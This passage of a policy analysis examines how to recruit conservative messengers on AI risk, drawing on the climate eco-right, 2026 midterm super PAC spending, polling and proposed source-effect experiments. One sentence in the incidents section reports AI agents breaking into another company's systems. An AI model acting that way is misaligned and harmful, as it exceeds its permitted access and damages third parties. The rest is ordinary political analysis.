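The 31-point gap between MAGA and non-MAGA Republicans suggests that a conservative speaker would find more listeners among the non-MAGA group, half of whom disapprove of what Trump is doing on AI. Bannon's audience, however, is mostly MAGA. The gap doesn't measure Trump's influence, because people who already agree with him are more likely to call themselves MAGA.

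### Money and the charge of being a front

Companies and investors have also organized politically against strict AI rules. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The network supports a single national framework in place of state laws. According to HR NEWS, it has a separate arm for each party, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats, so a Republican candidate hears from a group that presents itself as Republican.

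Outside the network, its donors also give mainly to Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

Advocates of stricter AI rules also have money. Public First, which supports such rules, says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In climate, by contrast, the eco-right had a tiny share of the funding. Public First has its own Republican arm, but the network's money comes from Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and other safety advocates.

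Opponents have two ways to discredit a conservative who warns about AI. They can say he is helping one company burden its competitors. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". They can also say he is a front for the left and point to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major Democratic donor whose philanthropy has paid for much of the work on AI safety.

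Both charges have some basis in who funds the field, but neither bears on whether AI is dangerous. A new nonprofit with a Republican director and unnamed funders is more vulnerable to them than Bannon, whose dislike of technology billionaires is easy to explain without donors. But the industry's own political spending of over $100 million weakens its complaints about money, and conservatives who distrust Silicon Valley may discount what the industry's super PACs tell them.

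### The November 2026 elections

AI was a campaign issue by November. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the AI super PACs had already changed tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. By Sledge's count, as summarised by HR NEWS, the two biggest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped, with only 5 percent of their direct spending going to contested general elections.

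The best-known candidate they backed in the general election was Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Two committees in or close to Leading the Future spent about $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, though NDTV Profit puts the network's own share at $4.1 million. She lost with 46.5 percent of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Two House candidates the network supported, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost.

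Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That can't be true of the super PACs' candidates overall, because 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future won. Many of those winners held safe seats and would have won without help. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races, a lower rate, but possibly only because the group chose harder races.

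Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. If voters had been punishing Republicans for siding with the AI industry, those who favoured stricter rules should have done better. We can't rule that out without knowing how close their races were, but a national wave against the party is a simpler explanation for both sets of defeats.

The industry won its clearest victory in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and he lost in June even though the other side spent $15 million. The group's advertising may not have decided the race, but state legislators considering such a law will remember his defeat, much as Republicans remembered Inglis's.

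The elections may matter more for what each party says next. Democrats who ran against data centres and technology billionaires won in Texas and Ohio. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, said the new majority must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. The two best-known incoming House members who wrote state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, are both Democrats.

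In April 2026 Americans were about evenly split over which party they trusted more on AI, but by October Democrats led by 26 to 19 percent in the ABC poll. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* had found a significant Democratic advantage in September, although Labow's figures from the same month were almost level, at 23 to 21 percent. "Neither" was the most common answer in both the ABC and AP-NORC polls, so most people don't yet think of AI as a Democratic cause. More Republicans may start to see it as one if Democrats spend the next two years investigating AI companies.

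### What an experiment would need to show

Polls can't measure how much a conservative speaker adds to the effect of a warning about AI. Hawley, Bannon and Blackburn speak about different dangers to different audiences, and Republicans were already more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021, before most of these speakers took up the subject. Measuring the speaker's effect would take an experiment that varied only the speaker's name on a warning about loss of control.

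The sample would have to be large if the effect is as small as it was in the geoengineering survey. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference on a question that splits Republicans evenly, each version would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.04² ≈ 2,450 Republicans

That is almost as many people as the ABC poll surveyed across all parties. With three named speakers and one unnamed speaker, the study would need nearly 10,000 Republicans. Some of them should also read a reply in which Trump calls the warning a hoax, because a conservative who speaks up about AI can expect such a reply.

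## What the climate record implies for recruiting conservative voices on AI risk

The eco-right's history suggests seven pieces of advice for people who want more conservatives to warn about AI, though there is little evidence for most of them.

| Advice | Climate finding behind it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit people who hold power | Baker and Shultz never got their plan introduced as a bill | Weak: one case, and the tax might have failed anyway |
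| Recruit before party leaders oppose you | Voters split on climate as their leaders did | Fair as a pattern, but nobody has tested the timing |
| Have both parties' figures speak together | Views tend to converge when leaders agree, but Democratic cues may repel Republicans | Weak, and it points both ways |
| Let recruits choose policies their voters accept | Conservatives liked an import fee far more than carbon regulation | Good for polls, weaker for votes |
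| Protect recruits from primary challenges | Inglis lost his seat | Weak: most Republicans who broke ranks didn't lose a primary |
| Disclose funding | Critics attacked the eco-right's liberal donors | Weak: nobody has traced a vote to the charge |
| Judge success by votes | 23 of 24 House Republicans who had defended the energy credits voted to cut them | Strong |

### Whom to recruit, and when

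The climate record suggests that recruiting sitting senators would not be enough. Baker and Shultz had prestige but no votes in Congress. Inglis, Curbelo and Fitzpatrick were all in Congress when they proposed carbon taxes, and their bills failed too. The climate plans lacked someone who could speak for the Republican Party, and almost nobody can do that while Trump is president.

Ordinary members of Congress are still useful because their votes count. A spokesman for Leading the Future told NDTV Profit that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats won Congress in 2026 but fell far short of those numbers, so any law on AI risk will need Republican votes. Celeste Maloy of Utah, one of the Republicans whom Public First supported, has already introduced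 a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

McCain's experience counts against the advice to recruit early, because he was pressing for cap-and-trade in 2003 and almost all House Republicans still voted against it in 2009. The eco-right groups all started after the parties had split on climate, so we can't learn from their record whether an earlier start would have helped.

It is too late to reach Republicans before Trump takes a position on AI, but many of them haven't settled on one themselves. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes three camps on the right and calls AI a rare issue on which politicians, commentators and voters are still making up their minds. In *The Flood*, Leicht suggests using political money to help 2028 presidential hopefuls find ways to talk about AI safety. Starting early with these candidates seems more useful than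 trying to change Trump's mind, since one of them may soon lead the party.

### Speaking with Democrats

A joint appearance by a Republican and a Democrat gives Republican voters a cue from each party, and the climate studies don't show which cue has more influence. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) is mildly encouraging for joint appearances. Among Republicans, hearing someone from the other party agree with them reduced hostility between the parties, while hearing a fellow Republican disagree had no clear effect. The second result is discouraging for lone dissenters such as Inglis. But the experiment used contact through AI rather than real politicians, and it measured feelings about the parties, not support for any policy.

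Campaigners have tried both bipartisan and conservative-only approaches. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026, as The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* reports. Humans First campaigns for stronger AI rules. According to The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the group, it began as a bipartisan project, then made the Republican activist Amy Kremer its chair and decided to work only with conservatives. Its progressive staff left to form a separate organisation.

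### Letting recruits choose the policy

The polling on the Foreign Pollution Fee Act supports this advice fairly well, but the American Conservation Coalition's experience is a reason for caution, because recruits who choose freely may pick what their party already wants.

Recruits may also misjudge what their voters will accept. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting control of chips. Some conservative men also feared that American rules would not bind China, but most of these men still supported a binding international agreement. Reactions to test scripts are weak evidence of national opinion, and in a national poll six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI rules. Still, recruits should find out what their voters think before ruling out a policy on their behalf.

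### Primaries and donors

Of the 14 House Republicans who voted for cap-and-trade in 2009 or against the 2018 resolution opposing carbon taxes, only one lost a primary soon afterwards. So it may be cheaper to tell nervous members about this record than to spend millions defending them in primaries. But many of the 14 probably knew they were safe, and a member in a more conservative district could face worse odds.

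Threats against policymakers are also more explicit on AI than on climate. The Innovation Council, led by Trump's former deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, reportedly planned to spend $100 million on the midterms. According to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*, Budowich promised to "hold accountable" policymakers who didn't stand with the president.

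Industry super PAC spending can have less effect than it appears to. Al Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed" in a Republican primary in Montana, where an industry super PAC spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent, Aaron Flint. But Fox News reported that Flint also had Trump's endorsement. NDTV Profit found that Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he still came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

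Safety groups can also spend money to support Republicans. Public First's Republican committee, Defending Our Values, backed Scott Singer in a crowded House primary in Florida, according to KOTA's *Two House races take center stage* (2026). He won the nomination but lost to a Democrat in November. Such support can also hurt a candidate, because opponents can point to the network's funding from Anthropic to claim the candidate isn't independent.

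An experiment with a chatbot suggests how much that charge could weaken a messenger. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive. The study had 2,144 participants and found no clear difference between Republicans and Democrats. A senator has a reputation that a chatbot lacks, so the charge might hurt his persuasiveness less.

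Hiding donors to avoid this kind of attack could do a group more harm than disclosing them. Suppose disclosure makes a speaker 28 percent less persuasive and reporters have an 80 percent chance of finding a hidden donor. Hiding the donor then does less harm on average only if exposure would reduce the speaker's persuasiveness by less than 35 percent (28/0.8). The reduction could well be larger, since the audience would have reason to doubt the speaker's honesty as well as his independence.

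Reporters have already uncovered a good deal about funding. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs while listing transparency as its top AI policy issue. But disclosure won't satisfy every critic. amuse on X's *Far Left NGOs Invaded the Texas GOP Convention to Spread False Claims* concedes that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI has an authentic conservative résumé, then argues that this makes him useful to left-wing donors.

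### Counting votes

Some House Republicans signed letters defending the energy credits and then voted to cut them, which is a good reason not to judge a campaign by its members, signatures or friendly meetings. Votes can also mislead. The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws made opposition to the ban look broader than it was, and Congress votes on AI so rarely that a promising campaign could look like a failure for years.

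In the meantime, a campaign could judge recruits' commitment by what they say they will give up. Buddy Carter's remark that the energy credits weren't a red line was a better guide to his vote than his signature. The campaign could ask each recruit whether they would vote against a bill they otherwise liked to protect a provision on AI testing, and whether they would say so in public.

### Where AI differs from climate

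A carbon tax raises prices for drivers and threatens jobs in coal, oil and gas, many of them in Republican states. Safety rules for the most advanced AI systems would mostly cost a handful of companies and their investors. Solution aversion should therefore be weaker for AI, which helps conservative speakers. They can also point to more immediate harms, such as what a chatbot told a constituent's child. That advantage is smaller when they talk about loss of control, which has no obvious victims in their districts.

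Concentrated costs also create a determined opponent. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that climate became polarised because the remedies threatened industries, which spent decades portraying the issue as left-wing, and because the remedies resembled policies the left already wanted, such as regulation and international coordination. Both could happen to AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders had given over $180 million to political groups tied to the industry by September 2026. That total includes Anthropic's money, which mostly supports stricter rules.

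Many conservatives already distrust technology companies, which gives AI risk an advantage over climate as a cause. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, reports that voters agreed more with statements by Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. The institute campaigns for safeguards, so its survey isn't neutral. Distrust of technology also extends to the technology fortunes that fund AI safety. The X account amuse argues that large AI companies want safety rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. That argument should appeal most to people who already suspect the industry.

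Opinion on AI also seems less fixed. In the Annenberg survey comparing Harris with Trump, the parties were 65 points apart on AI regulation and 75 on immigration. The gap on AI was still large, but it was the smallest of any issue in the survey, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

Views that aren't fixed can move in either direction. *Support for AI Development* (2024) found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the White House and Congress, and suggested that people may like powerful technologies more when their own party is in charge. If so, Republicans might grow more worried under a Democratic president even without a conservative messenger.

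The biggest disadvantage is that the opposition comes from a sitting Republican president. Trump opposed climate action too, but only after much of his party had. On AI he is trying to lead voters who mostly disagree with him. In September 2026 he called advocates of a slowdown part of a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026). In a leaked memo that month, his own pollster warned candidates that unqualified support for more data centres was "a losing position".

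For now, Trump's opposition makes it much harder to win Republican votes for a bill he attacks. But opponents of climate policy had pledges, scorecards and a network of free-market groups that would outlast any one leader. If resistance to AI bills depends mainly on Trump, it could fade when he leaves office in January 2029. That is less certain because the AI industry could fund the next leader who agrees with him.

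### The argument over conservative outreach

*Making a conservative case for alignment* is an essay by people who had pitched Republican lawmakers on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They reported a warm response, especially to the idea of a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Lawmakers who like a large national security project may not like limits on companies, so their response is weak evidence that they would vote for such limits. The essay's stronger point is that few of the people seeking conservative support are conservative themselves. More than 98 percent of the effective altruists and alignment researchers the writers had surveyed did not identify as conservative. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them work on or fund AI safety.) A group like this will struggle to judge which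 conservatives other conservatives trust.

In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Steinhauser and his wife Randan, also a Republican organiser, defended gradual work with parents, churches and people protesting against data centres. They think this work builds the coalition needed to regulate superintelligence. Their interviewer, Liron Shapira, doubted that it would work in time. The climate record gives him some support. Republicans who came to favour nuclear power or clean-energy credits didn't go on to support limits on emissions, and parents who want safer chatbots may likewise not go on to support limits on superintelligence.

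A reader replying to *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argued that the AI safety movement should be warier of power and should therefore shift left. This is not a strong reason to avoid conservatives, since Hawley and Bannon are also wary of powerful technology companies.

Conservatives who reject the outreach mostly say it is a front. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) cites reports by Fox News and NBC News that Humans First started with a loan and staff from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It also reports that few people came to five of the protests. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces shared donors and friendships among people who called for a slowdown.

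These critics are probably right about many of the links, and a conservative should want to know about them before joining. But the links don't show that the warnings are false. They also can't explain Republican opinion, since Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021, years before Humans First existed. The poor turnout may be a more useful criticism, because it suggests the group hadn't yet turned that worry into a movement.

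The American Conservative gives conservatives a reason to care that does not depend on these donors. It argues that people who want to conserve their institutions and way of life should be wary of swift, radical change, including change from technology companies.

### When recruits change the goal

In October 2026 Humans First published an "America First AI Policy". *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes its headline proposals. Export controls could reduce AI risk by slowing a rival that might otherwise push American companies to cut corners. It is harder to see how visa restrictions would reduce that risk. They may please the group's supporters, but a law containing only visa restrictions would not reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

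Allies can also rule out a compromise. Leicht gives the example of the Great American AI Act, a draft from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI and strengthened the government's testing centre, in return for overriding many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks these groups had tied themselves to the broad alliance that defeated the 2025 ban on state laws. Most of the alliance's members, including child-safety groups and populists, would never give up state laws for rules on advanced AI.

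Leicht liked the draft and admits that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway. The groups may also get a better deal by waiting. But his example shows how allies recruited to block one bill can limit which bills a movement can later support. A safety group could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what it would compromise to get, such as mandatory testing of the most advanced systems, and telling recruits before they join.

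### Other ways to spend the money

In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win Republicans over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is almost nine times the Climate Leadership Council's 2018 revenue. If the project fails, its backers will be less able than the eco-right was to blame a lack of money.

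Some of the money for recruiting conservative voices could reasonably go to alternatives. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, with persuading over a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. That is a lot for three people, but House Republicans also backed the energy credits publicly, so such support may not hold when it comes to a vote. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* recommends annual bipartisan briefings and a law requiring companies to report safety incidents, so that politicians start from the same facts. Leicht wants donors to fund a wider range of groups, partly because large, visible spending by a few provokes a backlash.

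Preparing for incidents may be the best alternative. In September 2026 the pollster David Shor said that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the previous year. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi attributes the surge of attention to the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and to an Anthropic researcher's resignation in protest. No messenger in the climate experiments had nearly as large an effect. Even so, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. A group with a bill ready and a few Republican sponsors could make use of the next surge, so this approach still requires some recruiting.

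### A test of the source effect

A project like Public First Action's could test whether the speaker matters before spending most of its budget. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, provide a good model. They had people listen to speeches on immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and compared these with versions recorded by an actor. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which voters judged quotations about AI without the speakers' names. That gives a baseline, but measuring the speaker's effect would require showing other voters the same quotations with the names attached.

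An AI experiment could use one warning about loss of control in five versions: from an unnamed speaker, a sitting Republican senator, a retired Republican, a Democrat, and the senator and the Democrat together. Suppose half of Republicans would agree with the warning anyway. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions, each would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 Republicans

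The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, the 0.84 sets the 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and the 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly. Testing five versions would take about 7,850 Republicans. If each costs $10, which is a guess, the total would be under $80,000, or about half a percent of the $15 million.

The experiment should also check whether people noticed who was speaking. If only 80 percent did, a 5-point effect would shrink to 4 points, and each version would need over 50 percent more people to detect it. Respondents should say whether they support a specific bill, whether they would choose a candidate because of it, and whether they see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Democrats should take part too, in case a conservative speaker loses as many Democratic supporters as he gains Republican ones.

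Testing a hostile reply from Trump as well would take more people. The study would need about 3,140 Republicans in each of four groups (named or unnamed speaker, with or without the reply) to detect whether the reply wipes out a 5-point effect, and about 12,500 in each to detect whether it halves the effect. Few projects could afford the larger sample.

The researchers should ask the same people again a month later. If only half respond, the researchers would have to start with twice as many people. They could also offer everyone a chance to send a message to their representative, which takes more effort than ticking a box. Few people would accept, so if the named speaker raised the share who did from 2 to 3 percent, the experiment would need about 3,800 Republicans per version to detect the increase.
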